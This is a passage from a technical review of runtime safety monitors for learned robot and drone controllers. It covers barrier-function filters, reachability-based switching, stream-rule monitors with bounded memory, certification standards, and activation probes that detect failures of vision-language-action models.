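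Timing was another weakness, because an algorithm that keeps refining its answer until time runs out has no fixed amount of work from which engineers could calculate a worst-case execution time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, show that a single factor can set both the precision and the maximum number of passes through the main loop. The monitor could then use the time left before its deadline to choose a precision at which it is certain to finish. The lowest bound on execution time they obtained on an Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller was 32.9 milliseconds. That is more than three cycles of a 100 Hz loop, and a drone flying at 8 m/s covers 26 centimetres in that time.

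### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

The checks so far give a yes or no answer, and a "no" hands the robot to the fallback. A safety filter instead looks for the nearest command that would be safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, which resembles a barrier certificate but doesn't assume a particular fallback. It only requires that some available command keeps h from falling too fast. For a robot whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the inequality is

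∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α plays the same role as σ above. In each cycle, the filter takes the learned controller's command u_L and solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖u − u_L‖², subject to the inequality for every obstacle and to u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and reliably. If u_L already satisfies everything, the filter leaves it alone. With one obstacle and no limits on u, no solver is needed. The inequality takes the form a · u ≥ b, and if u_L violates it, the solution is

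u = u_L + a(b − a · u_L)/‖a‖²

For motion in a plane, once a and b are known, this takes six multiplications and a division.

An acceleration command affects position only through velocity, so engineers have to differentiate h twice before the command u appears. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) uses the condition ḧ + 4ḣ + 4h ≥ 0, where h is the squared distance to an obstacle's center minus the square of the minimum allowed distance.

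Suppose a drone is 5 metres from the center of an obstacle, must stay at least 2 metres from that center, and is flying straight at it at 3 m/s. Then h = 21 and ḣ = −30. If u is the acceleration away from the obstacle, ḧ = 18 + 10u. The condition becomes 10u − 18 ≥ 0, so the drone has to brake at 1.8 m/s² or more.

In Rahmadiansah's simulations, a quadrotor followed a path that ran through one or three obstacles. With one obstacle, the filter raised the typical distance from the path from 0.05 to 0.91 metres. Most of that increase was unavoidable, because without the filter the quadrotor went 1.6 metres into the forbidden zone. With three obstacles, raising the speed from 0.6 to 1.6 times normal increased the typical distance from the path from 0.62 to 0.95 metres and the share of commands the filter altered from 36% to 52%.

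#### Filtering on board a quadrotor

Filters that output an acceleration rely on another controller to tilt the drone and produce that acceleration, which may not happen in time. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) therefore filter the thrust and the turning forces directly. A turning force changes the rotation rate, then the tilt, then the velocity and then the position, so they had to differentiate h four times.

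Their filter ran at 250 Hz on the drone's NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX and finished within the 4-millisecond cycle. The main controller ran on the same computer. It was an optimization program, not a neural network, but the filter would treat a network's commands the same way. A motion-capture system in the room supplied position data, so the onboard computer did not have to find the obstacles or locate the drone.

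In 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided, but in 39 it got stuck beside an obstacle and never reached its goal. The filter finds the smallest safe change to the current command, so when the target is directly behind an obstacle, the drone can hover in front of the obstacle indefinitely. The success rate varied little with the number of obstacles, ranging from 84% to 89%.

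Three real flights past nine obstacles also ended without a collision. In one, h fell to 0.003. For obstacles of the size used, the formula for h puts the drone about half a centimetre or less from the boundary. Liu and colleagues give the distance as 5.5 centimetres, but that is the square root of h. The drone still had room because the boundary included padding for its own size. Rahmadiansah's simulated drone likewise passed within a millimetre of its boundary. Such a filter can let the robot reach the limit, so its safety margin depends largely on the padding.

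#### When no safe command exists

The quadratic program may have no solution even when the drone can still stop in time. In the example above, the filter required braking at 1.8 m/s². If the drone can brake at only 1.6 m/s², no allowed command satisfies the inequality, yet braking at that rate would stop the drone in 2.8 metres, and it has 3. This happens because the inequality also limits how quickly the drone may approach the boundary.

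Rahmadiansah tested this by lowering the acceleration limit. With a limit of 0.75 m/s², the program always had a solution. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², it had no solution at 352 of the recorded time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into the forbidden zone. At those steps the simulation applied the original command, reduced to fit the limit, which does not guarantee safety. Several obstacles can also leave the program without a solution, even when the drone could satisfy each inequality separately, because they may require accelerations in conflicting directions.

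One remedy is to give the filter a fallback. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) uses a simple controller that levels the drone, brakes and hovers, and that by design never exceeds the motors' limits. In each cycle, the filter simulates this controller from the current state and checks that the drone would avoid every obstacle and settle into a safe hover. It then solves the quadratic program with constraints that keep such an escape available. If the program has no solution, the drone carries out the fallback's command. Tscholl and colleagues prove that this command meets the underlying safety condition whenever the simulated escape is safe and ends with some margin. However, the filter must exclude states from which this escape would fail, even if another maneuver would work.

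The fallback also takes more computing. In four test flights, the map consisted of 87,356 small ellipsoids reconstructed from camera images. The filter ran on a laptop on the ground at 20 Hz and took 34 milliseconds per cycle on average. It exceeded its 50-millisecond limit in 7 of 4,092 cycles, and the optimization problem had no solution in one cycle. Commands took about 80 milliseconds to reach the motors. The drone was outside the set covered by the proof in 2.8% of cycles, largely because of this delay and differences between the real motors and the model, but it stayed at least 17 centimetres from every obstacle. The fallback resolves the objection in theory, but these flights don't show that a small drone could compute it on board.

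### Changing the recoverable set during operation

Another way to reduce conservatism is to start with a small recoverable set and enlarge it to cover states the learned controller tries to enter. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (2023). When a command would take the car outside the recoverable set, the monitor places a small box around the predicted state and uses reachability analysis to check whether the fallback could keep the car safe starting from any state in the box. If so, it expands the set to include the box and every state the fallback would pass through from there.

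The next time the car enters that area, no new proof is needed. The number of proofs therefore fell after the first lap, but it leveled off at about 40 per lap because the car never repeated its path exactly. Larger boxes cover more ground but are harder to prove safe. When Maderbacher and colleagues made the boxes four times as wide, the number of successful additions dropped from 2,945 to 803, and the fallback stepped in 268 times instead of 123.

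On a desktop computer, the initial set took about 20 minutes to compute, each new proof took less than a second, and an ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds. That test alone would fill a 100 Hz control cycle, and most robots carry much slower computers. A robot can run the proofs in a background process or on another computer and use its fallback in the meantime. It then loses some performance, but only on its first visit to an area.

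Jäger and colleagues do all the proofs in advance and assemble the recoverable set from stored pieces. Their robot follows a path along a sidewalk and must stay within one metre of it. Its state consists of its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so the researchers computed a separate recoverable set for each narrow range of curvature. On board, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and accepts only states that are in the sets for all the curvatures the robot may meet. The limits needed for sharp bends therefore no longer apply on gentle stretches.

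The design also has several fallback controllers, and the monitor allows a command if any one of them could recover from the result. In simulation, the robot strayed an average of 44 centimetres from the path before the monitor switched with two fallbacks, compared with 41 and 39 centimetres with each one alone.

The stored sets make the check fast. Over 81,749 decisions on the robot's Intel Core i7 processor, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues say the gap needs further study. Nobody has timed the check on a microcontroller. The approach may also be hard to extend to robots with more state variables. The researchers divided the two-dimensional state space into at most 1,024 cells by halving it up to ten times. Ten halvings would be too few to divide every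 dimension of a 12-state quadrotor's state space once.

On the real robot, errors in the model reduced performance far more than the second fallback had improved it. In simulations that matched the model exactly, predicting one cycle ahead was enough, and the robot used up to 98 centimetres of its one-metre margin without crossing the limit. The real robot had wheel slip and delays that the model left out, and with the same one-cycle prediction it broke the limit with every choice of fallback. Predicting 10 cycles ahead removed most of the violations, but preventing all of them required 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds. With that setting and both fallbacks, the robot never strayed more than 58 centimetres, which left 42 centimetres of the margin unused. A more accurate model might recover much of that distance without a more elaborate check.

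The table lists the published figures. They come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A cell is empty where the researchers gave no figure.

| Method | Onboard cost | Guarantee | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 20 multiplications for 4 states, 156 for 12, plus the prediction | Safe inside the ellipsoid if the linear model holds | Fills at most 31% of a 4-state box and 0.03% of a 12-state box |
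| Barrier certificate, Damare and colleagues | Polynomial of 41 to 92 terms, plus its derivatives, every 3.2 ms | Safe if the model is exact and free of noise | Switched about 3 control periods before a violation |
| Online reachability, Bak and colleagues and Lübke and Schupp | Worst-case bound of 32.9 ms on a microcontroller | Safe if the model covers the real motion | Region more than twice as large as with the earlier method |
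| Control barrier filter, Liu and colleagues | Under 4 ms on a Jetson Orin NX | Safe while the program has a solution | Stuck in 39 of 300 simulated flights |
| Filter with certified fallback, Tscholl and colleagues | | Safe while the simulated escape is safe and the model holds | |
| Growing recoverable set, Maderbacher and colleagues | | Safe wherever a proof has succeeded | 123 to 268 fallback interventions in simulation, depending on box size |
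| Stored sets with several fallbacks, Jäger and colleagues | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst, on a Core i7 | Safe if the model and the curvature estimate are right | 42 cm of a 1 m margin unused at the setting that was always safe |

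## What can a rule-based monitor check with very little memory, and how is it verified?

The checks described so far compare the robot's state with a set of safe states, so they are only as good as the state estimate. Some faults are easier to describe with rules about readings over time. For example, a height reading shouldn't suddenly jump by 50 metres, and a GPS receiver shouldn't stop sending data for three seconds. Engineers can write such rules in a small formal language and compile them into a monitor. If the language is restricted enough, the compiler can also calculate how much memory and time the monitor will need before the robot moves.

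### From a written rule to a fixed amount of memory

RTLola is one such language. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that RTLola's rules are built from streams, which are sequences of values over time. Input streams carry the sensor readings, output streams carry values the monitor calculates from them, and triggers are conditions that raise an alarm.

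Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, use a suspicious jump in altitude as an introductory example:

1. The input stream is the height reported by the altimeter.
2. Once a second, the monitor calculates the average height over the last two minutes.
3. Whenever a new reading arrives, the monitor calculates how far it is from the latest average.
4. If the difference is more than 50, the monitor raises a warning.

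The rule is easy to read, but its numbers must be chosen carefully. If the heights are in metres, a drone that leaves level flight and climbs at 1 m/s will be 50 metres above its two-minute average after about 71 seconds, so an ordinary climb sets off the alarm. But if a faulty altimeter suddenly reads 40 metres too high in level flight, the alarm stays off because the error is below the 50-metre limit.

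The compiler can bound the memory because a rule can look back only a fixed number of steps. For example, if a rule compares the current distance to an obstacle with the previous one, the monitor stores one old distance. For each stream, the compiler finds the furthest that any rule looks back and reserves that much space. It also rejects circular definitions, in which a value depends on itself at the same moment. A running total is allowed because it depends only on its own previous value.

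Averages over a period are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many readings will arrive in, say, two minutes. In *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2019) divide the period into buckets. The altitude rule needs its average only once a second, so it doesn't matter when within a second a reading arrived. The monitor keeps one bucket per second, containing the sum and count of that second's readings, and discards the oldest bucket when it starts a new one.

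A two-minute average therefore needs 120 buckets. At 8 bytes each, they take just under 1 KB, however fast the altimeter sends readings. Storing all 12,000 readings from a 100 Hz altimeter would take 48 KB. The method works for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums, because the monitor can combine the results from separate buckets. It doesn't work for a median, since the medians of two buckets don't determine the median of both together.

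Rules can also compare one sensor with another. A monitor can add up accelerometer readings over time to get a velocity, add up the velocities to get a position, and compare that with the GPS position. One rule in the 2020 paper raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than half a metre. This comparison can work only briefly, because small errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds. The full set of rules avoids this problem by comparing changes in speed averaged over the last 10 seconds.

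### Three sets of rules for a helicopter

Baumeister and colleagues wrote their rules for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter that can carry 85 kg and that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses for research. One set of rules enforces a geofence, a virtual boundary around the area where the helicopter may fly. Another checks individual sensors and raises an alarm if, for instance, fewer than ten GPS updates arrive in three seconds. The last compares GPS readings with accelerometer readings.

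They compiled each set for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so that the monitor shares no processor time or memory with the flight software. The design software estimated what each set would need:

| Rule set | Memory | Power when idle | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence with 12 sides | 357 bytes | 149 mW | 1.9 W |
| Sensor validation | 599 bytes | 156 mW | 2.1 W |
| GPS against accelerometer | 430 bytes | 150 mW | 1.9 W |

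The memory would fit easily on any chip discussed so far. The power use is less impressive, since a small Raspberry Pi computer also peaks at about 2.1 watts (1.1 watts when idle), and the microcontroller on which Cao and colleagues timed their networks drew about one milliwatt. The FPGA's advantages are that it evaluates many rules at once and cannot slow down the flight computer.

Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying recorded sensor data through the same kind of computer that the helicopter carries, but the monitor had not yet flown when the paper appeared. In a recorded reconnaissance mission, it caught all 12 crossings of the geofence. Another recording came from an aircraft pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected signals caused GPS speed errors of up to 1.5 m/s. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS alone and 36 about disagreement between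 the GPS and the accelerometer. Many of these alarms had the same cause, such as too few satellites in view. The replays show that the rules detect real faults, but Baumeister and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and a recording cannot show whether the helicopter would have responded in time.

### Leaving room to stop

RTLola's geofence rule checks whether the line from the helicopter's previous position to its current one crosses any side of the fence. The rule needs only one stored position, but it raises the alarm after the helicopter has crossed, so a monitor that has to keep a drone inside the fence must act earlier.

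de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, add two distances to find how early. One is the farthest the drone can travel before the next check, δ_P. The other is the farthest it can coast while a correction takes effect, δ_B. For a fence whose right-hand side is at X_max, the monitor steers the drone away when

X_max − x ≤ δ_B + δ_P

It applies the same test to the other three sides. The team tried this on a small Parrot drone in a room with motion-capture cameras. A person with a game controller stood in for the learned controller, since nobody could predict the person's commands either.

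The four comparisons take almost no time, but the team ran them through Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, so that they could verify and combine rules in the same form. They could not guarantee a worst-case execution time for the solver, even after storing earlier results to speed it up, so a separate timer made the drone hover whenever the check ran late. The timer was needed, and it kept the drone inside the fence. A compiled rule with a fixed list of operations would avoid most of this timing problem.

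How often the monitor must check depends on the robot and the maneuver it needs to make. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, from NASA's Langley Research Center, includes the time between checks in its safety proofs. The proofs use PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof, and treat the learned controller as a black box with a limited speed.

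In one example, two drones fly straight at each other, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. Each flies at up to V, they must stay D apart, and the fallback can accelerate sideways at A. The learned controller may stay in control while the gap is greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where τ is the longest time between checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move D sideways, and 2V is the speed at which the two approach each other. With D = 10 metres, V = 10 m/s and A = 5 m/s², moving aside takes 2 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second can wait until the gap is down to 52 metres, while one that checks once a second has to act at 70. The proof also requires τ to be shorter than the sideways maneuver, in this case 2 seconds.

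Another of their examples is a geofence for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop and hover. The learned controller flies the aircraft inside a circle. Around the circle is a warning zone, where the fallback turns the aircraft back. The zone has to be wide enough for the distance flown between checks plus the turn. For an aircraft flying at 20 m/s with a turning radius of 50 metres and one check per second, the zone must be a little over 70 metres wide.

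### Rules about messages, cameras and chemicals

Some faults don't show up in a drone's speed or attitude. In MAVLink, a common protocol for messages between drones and ground stations, the ground station uploads a route by announcing the number of waypoints and then sending them in order. One such fault, a bug in the ArduPilot autopilot, once let a drone accept fewer waypoints than the station had announced, so it could fly a mixture of the old and new routes.

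A monitor can catch this by remembering the announced number and the next waypoint due. Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) generate such monitors from a description of the permitted message order in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*. The resulting C code never requests extra memory while it runs. In simulation, it added about a quarter as much delay as an earlier version written in a language that needed a large runtime system.

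#### A network that follows a runway

NASA's R2U2 evaluates rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this has been true for ten seconds". *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies R2U2 to an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers.

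He and Schumann list 28 rules based on signals the monitor reads once a second. Under one rule, the aircraft must not be near the right edge of the runway and pointing farther right for more than 10 seconds. Checking this takes two comparisons and a counter. Other rules raise an alarm if the network's output freezes or jumps, if the camera image is too dark, or if the aircraft weaves down the runway.

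Some rules came from testing the network in a flight simulator. All its training images were from 9 a.m., and when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway in the afternoon, the system effectively stopped working. One rule therefore allows it to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., although its performance was already falling after 2 p.m.

In simulation, one network also performed better overall but was sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the lens, while a second network tolerated dirt better. The monitor can therefore switch from the first network to the second when it detects dirt in those places, and it uses a conventional fallback only if neither network is suitable. Another rule limits how often it may switch. He and Schumann report how the networks performed in simulation, but not how well the monitor performed.

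#### Rules taken from a laboratory manual

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but they are written in ordinary language. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each rule into a form with six fields, including the substances involved, the actions it applies to and the response. A compiler turns the form into a check. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the monitor looks up the two substances in a table of dangerous combinations before the robot pours. The language model runs in advance, not while the robot is moving.

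Yang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated laboratory robot controlled by ACT, a neural network they trained on about 50 demonstrations of each task. Across 14 tasks, the monitor changed or blocked between 0.07% and 0.42% of commands. The success rate didn't fall on any task and rose by up to 13 percentage points, but the results varied so much between runs that the gains are uncertain.

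The monitor itself recorded the violations and could not record any it missed, so those low intervention rates don't show that the robot was safe. The researchers also ran a stress test with a weak controller that often poured unsafely. They scored every attempt afterwards with the same checker, whether or not the monitor had been active. The monitor intervened in 3.2% of steps, and with it active, the success rate rose from 10% to 40% and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt.

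A test on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them hazardous, gives a clearer picture of what the rules miss:

| Source of the rules | Hazards caught | Safe scenarios with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forms prepared by people | 54 of 70 | 4 of 30 |
| Forms from the trained language model | 41 of 70 | 7 of 30 |

Translation errors account for the 13 extra misses. The monitor missed the other 16 hazards even with the correct forms because it lacked the kind of check needed to detect them, such as tracking the heat released by a reaction.

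The paper's abstract also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% with the full system. The baseline used rules from the same language model before training, not an unmonitored robot. In all these tests, the simulator gave the monitor each container's contents, fill level and temperature. A real robot would have to measure or infer these, and acid in a beaker can look just like water.

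### Who checks the monitor?

NASA's Copilot is a rule language similar to RTLola that generates C code. A bug in its compiler could disable a correct rule. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the C code matches the rules it came from. It checks the compiler's output each time, which is a much smaller job than proving that the compiler is always right.

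Their example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18°C and off when it rises above 21°C. The C code keeps the five temperatures in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. The proof is by induction:

1. At the start, the array holds the same five values as the rule's own history.
2. Suppose the two agree at some later moment. Give both the same new temperature, without assuming anything about its value, and run each for one step. They still agree.
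3. At every step, the C code sends a heating command exactly when the rule calls for one, and with the same values attached.

CopilotVerifier breaks these claims into small logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. For the thermostat, it generates 5 statements for the starting values and 44 for a step. Of those 44, 30 show that the code never reads or writes outside the array. The tool also checks for operations that C leaves undefined, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store.

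Run on Copilot's own test examples, the tool found several bugs in the compiler, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. This bug could have affected a monitor only when a reading was exactly zero, a case ordinary testing might easily miss. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs.

CopilotVerifier checks the program after an ordinary C compiler has translated it without optimization, so a bug in a later stage of that compiler could still introduce an error. The proof shows that the code performs the same decimal arithmetic in the same order as the rule, but not that rounding errors are harmless. It also doesn't cover the code that responds to an alarm, which the user writes.

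Copilot monitors have flown on drones at NASA Langley. They watched for dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal, and gave a warning before the change took place. To justify flying them, the team gathered three kinds of evidence:

- CopilotVerifier's proof that the C code matched the rules.
- Randomized tests and memory measurements showing that the monitors stayed within limits on time and memory.
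- Randomized tests showing that the monitors did not crash.

Tests are weaker evidence than a proof, but they are more convincing than usual for Copilot's generated code. The code has no loops or recursion and its arrays have fixed sizes, so little could make one step take much longer than another.

### Is the rule itself right?

None of this shows that the engineers wrote the right rule. RTLola's published geofence rule seems to have a gap. When the helicopter's latitude hardly changes between two readings, as it might when flying due east, the usual formula for the crossing point would divide by almost zero, so the rule uses the helicopter's current latitude instead. But the rule also requires the crossing point to lie strictly between the last two latitudes, and the current latitude is one of those two. As printed, the rule would miss a crossing made on that heading. The monitor caught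 all 12 crossings in the replayed mission, so the test did not expose the gap. A tool like CopilotVerifier would not expose it either, because the compiled code would match the faulty rule.

Engineers can also make mistakes when they copy a proven condition into a monitor. In another example from Slagel and colleagues, one drone follows another, and the printed condition allows a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often. Less frequent checks actually require a larger gap, so this is probably a misprint. A monitor built from the printed condition would be unsafe despite the machine-checked proof.

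Even a correct rule depends on its sensor data. Many of He and Schumann's runway rules use the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position, so errors in that estimate also affect the rules. He and Schumann add readings from a navigation system such as GPS as a partial check, but treat those as unverified too. The rule about the time of day works without measuring the network's error, but someone had to discover the shadow before the rule could be written. A rule-based monitor can catch a problem that nobody has thought of only if the problem happens to break a rule written for something else.

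### What approval bodies ask for

The main industry standard for runtime assurance in aviation is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which remains in force. It describes an architecture that uses runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. A developer can therefore leave the neural network unverified, but the runtime assurance components, including the monitor and the switch, must still meet design assurance requirements. The standard also covers how to determine the safe boundaries.

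He and Schumann list objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first guidance on machine learning, issued in 2021 for systems at the lowest level of autonomy. Applicants have to document the network's training data, its design and how well it generalizes. They then have to decide whether this evidence, together with what they can explain about the network's behavior, is enough. If it isn't, they must add measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as a runtime monitor. Under these objectives, a monitor supplements the evidence about the network but does not replace it. An applicant would need to check the wording of the edition now in force.

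US military aircraft have to meet the criteria in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516. The current edition, 516D, came out on 29 May 2026. According to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), this edition separates the checks a developer must complete before flight testing from those that can come later.

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how a neural controller might satisfy these criteria, though it uses the previous edition, 516C. It considers a neural network whose commands pass through a safety filter. It reviews sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and identifies two criteria that the usual methods could not practically satisfy for a complex network. One requires developers to evaluate the software for its contribution to hazards. The other requires a plan for verifying every function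 of the system.

For both, Rowanhill and colleagues propose a structured argument in place of exhaustive testing of the network. Its two claims are that every command passes through the filter and that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. The evidence needed for the constraints includes peer review and sign-off by the responsible authority. The evidence needed for the filter's mathematics includes a derivation, limits on disturbances such as wind, and simulations of extreme cases. The study works through a design on paper, not an approved aircraft, and someone would have to map the argument onto the new edition.

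They acknowledge that their argument only partly satisfies the hazard criterion, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. For example, a filter that enforces a geofence could support the claim that a drone will not leave its area, but not the claim that the drone will never drop its cargo on someone inside it.

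## Can a small monitor catch the failures of a much larger model?

Many physical dangers, such as a robot getting too close to a wall or a humanoid starting to fall, are no harder to detect when the controller has billions of weights. Judging whether the robot has picked up the right cup is harder, because the monitor has to recognize cups and work out which one the instruction meant. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may have needed billions of weights to learn to do this.

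Writing down what counts as success is often the easy part of building a monitor. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and eventually reach the break room. One line of temporal logic expresses all three requirements. A small program could check this rule if it received the robot's location and the conference room's status at every moment. On a robot that sees through a camera, most of the capability the monitor needs is for working out those facts from the images.

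A small monitor can try to catch a much larger model's failures in two ways. It can look for signs that the controller is in trouble without knowing what success looks like, as a passenger can often tell that a driver is lost without knowing the route. Or it can reuse features the large model has already computed from the scene. Researchers have tried both on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which fail often. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed on 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but on only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones.

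### Signs of trouble

The simplest sign of failure is an unusual camera image. A small network learns what the camera saw during successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the current image differs too much from those. This method needs no examples of failure, but a VLA should cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects, so an unusual image doesn't mean it is failing.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared how well monitors detect failures on tasks included in their training and on tasks left out of it. They scored each monitor by AUROC, which is how often it rates a failed run as more alarming than a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Two monitors of camera images scored 0.87 and 0.88 on the included tasks, but only 0.66 and 0.67 on those left out.

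Another sign of failure is a controller that keeps changing its plan. A VLA usually outputs a chunk of several future actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive chunks overlap. Some monitors sample many alternative plans from the VLA at each step and measure how much they differ, which is slow. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) timed one such method, STAC, on an NVIDIA A800 server GPU and found that it raised the time per decision from 67 to 224 milliseconds.

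Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use only the plans that the VLA makes anyway. Their monitor takes the part of the last plan that the robot has not yet carried out and compares it with the new plan for the same moments:

disagreement = average of |old position − new position| / range of movement

The range of movement is how far the gripper travels along the same axis in the new plan. A 1-centimetre disagreement therefore counts ten times as much when the gripper is moving 2 centimetres as when it is moving 20. The monitor also smooths the score over time, because a robot may change its plan once for a good reason.

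VLA-FAIL adds a check on the VLA's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way from the camera image to an action. It measures how far the current activations f lie from those that the VLA produces on its training demonstrations:

distance = (f − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over the demonstrations, and Σ describes how the activations vary around it. This is the same ellipsoid test as before, applied to activations instead of positions and speeds. The VLAs in the study start each plan from random noise, which also changes the activations, so the monitor always uses the same noise for this calculation. The monitor raises an alarm if either check fails.

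Across six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each controller on each task, the two checks tended to catch different problems. Disagreement between plans revealed jerky movement, while unusual activations revealed when a robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement. Combining the checks usually helped, but on a kitchen task with the VLA π0.5, the combination scored 0.74 and plan disagreement alone scored 0.99. The score rewards both catching failures and raising few false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

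Over the six tasks, the combined monitor averaged 0.94 with X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion weights, and 0.77 with π0.5, which has 3.6 billion. These results do not establish that a larger controller is harder to monitor, because the two models also differ in design and the measure depends on how often the controller fails. Seligmann and colleagues also tested the monitor on altered versions of familiar tasks in simulation, but not on new tasks.

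An outside vision-language model can also act as a judge, using the camera images and the instruction to estimate whether the robot is making progress. It could in principle catch a robot that is smoothly doing the wrong thing, but it is slow. Robometer, a judge with 4 billion weights, took 550 milliseconds per estimate on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU when Bhardwaj and colleagues timed it. Some designs, such as Sentinel, therefore pair such a judge with a faster check on the actions.

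### Probes that read the controller's activations

A probe learns which patterns in the activations go with failure, rather than only measuring how unusual the activations are. Gu and colleagues ran VLAs on many tasks, saved the last layer's activations at each step, and labeled each run as a success or a failure. They didn't need to mark when a failure began. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, those from failing runs on different tasks moved into the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

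The SAFE monitor comes in two versions, each with only one or two layers. The plain version scores each step's activations between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the run. The other is an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. Averaged over four combinations of VLA and simulated benchmark, the plain version had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones, while the LSTM had 0.82 and 0.77. The best of several simpler methods, which check whether the current activations are closer to those of past failures or past successes, had 0.81 and 0.74. Training a network therefore made little difference on familiar tasks and a modest one on new tasks.

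#### Estimating how much of the task is left

Bhardwaj and colleagues do without failures altogether. Their probe estimates how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration that lasts T seconds, the right answer at time t is 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label anything. The probe is a single weighted sum of the activations, with about 2,000 weights, which makes it less than a millionth of the size of π0.5. The monitor compares the probe's estimate r with what should remain after t seconds of a run of average length m:

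score = r − (1 − t/m)

Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold.

In simulation, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.91 over whole runs on familiar tasks and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. The plain version of SAFE, which also learned from 300 failed runs, scored 0.93 and 0.90. The gap was wider when the monitors had to judge at each moment whether the robot had already failed. The probe then scored 0.79 on both familiar and new tasks, while SAFE scored 0.89 and 0.87.

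Some of the probe's accuracy on whole runs may come from elapsed time. If a failed run continues to the time limit, the share that should remain falls to zero and then becomes negative, so the score rises even if the probe's estimate never changes.

The results on a real Franka arm are harder to interpret, and the scores vary too much to show which monitor is best. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 runs of each of six tasks and report an average score of 0.78 for the progress probe, the highest of any monitor. But the probe's six task scores average 0.72, while those of LogpZO, which looks for unusual activations, average 0.76. The reported averages may pool the runs in some other way. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, worse than guessing, yet it scored 0.84 when that task was left out of its training.

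#### Raising the alarm before the failure

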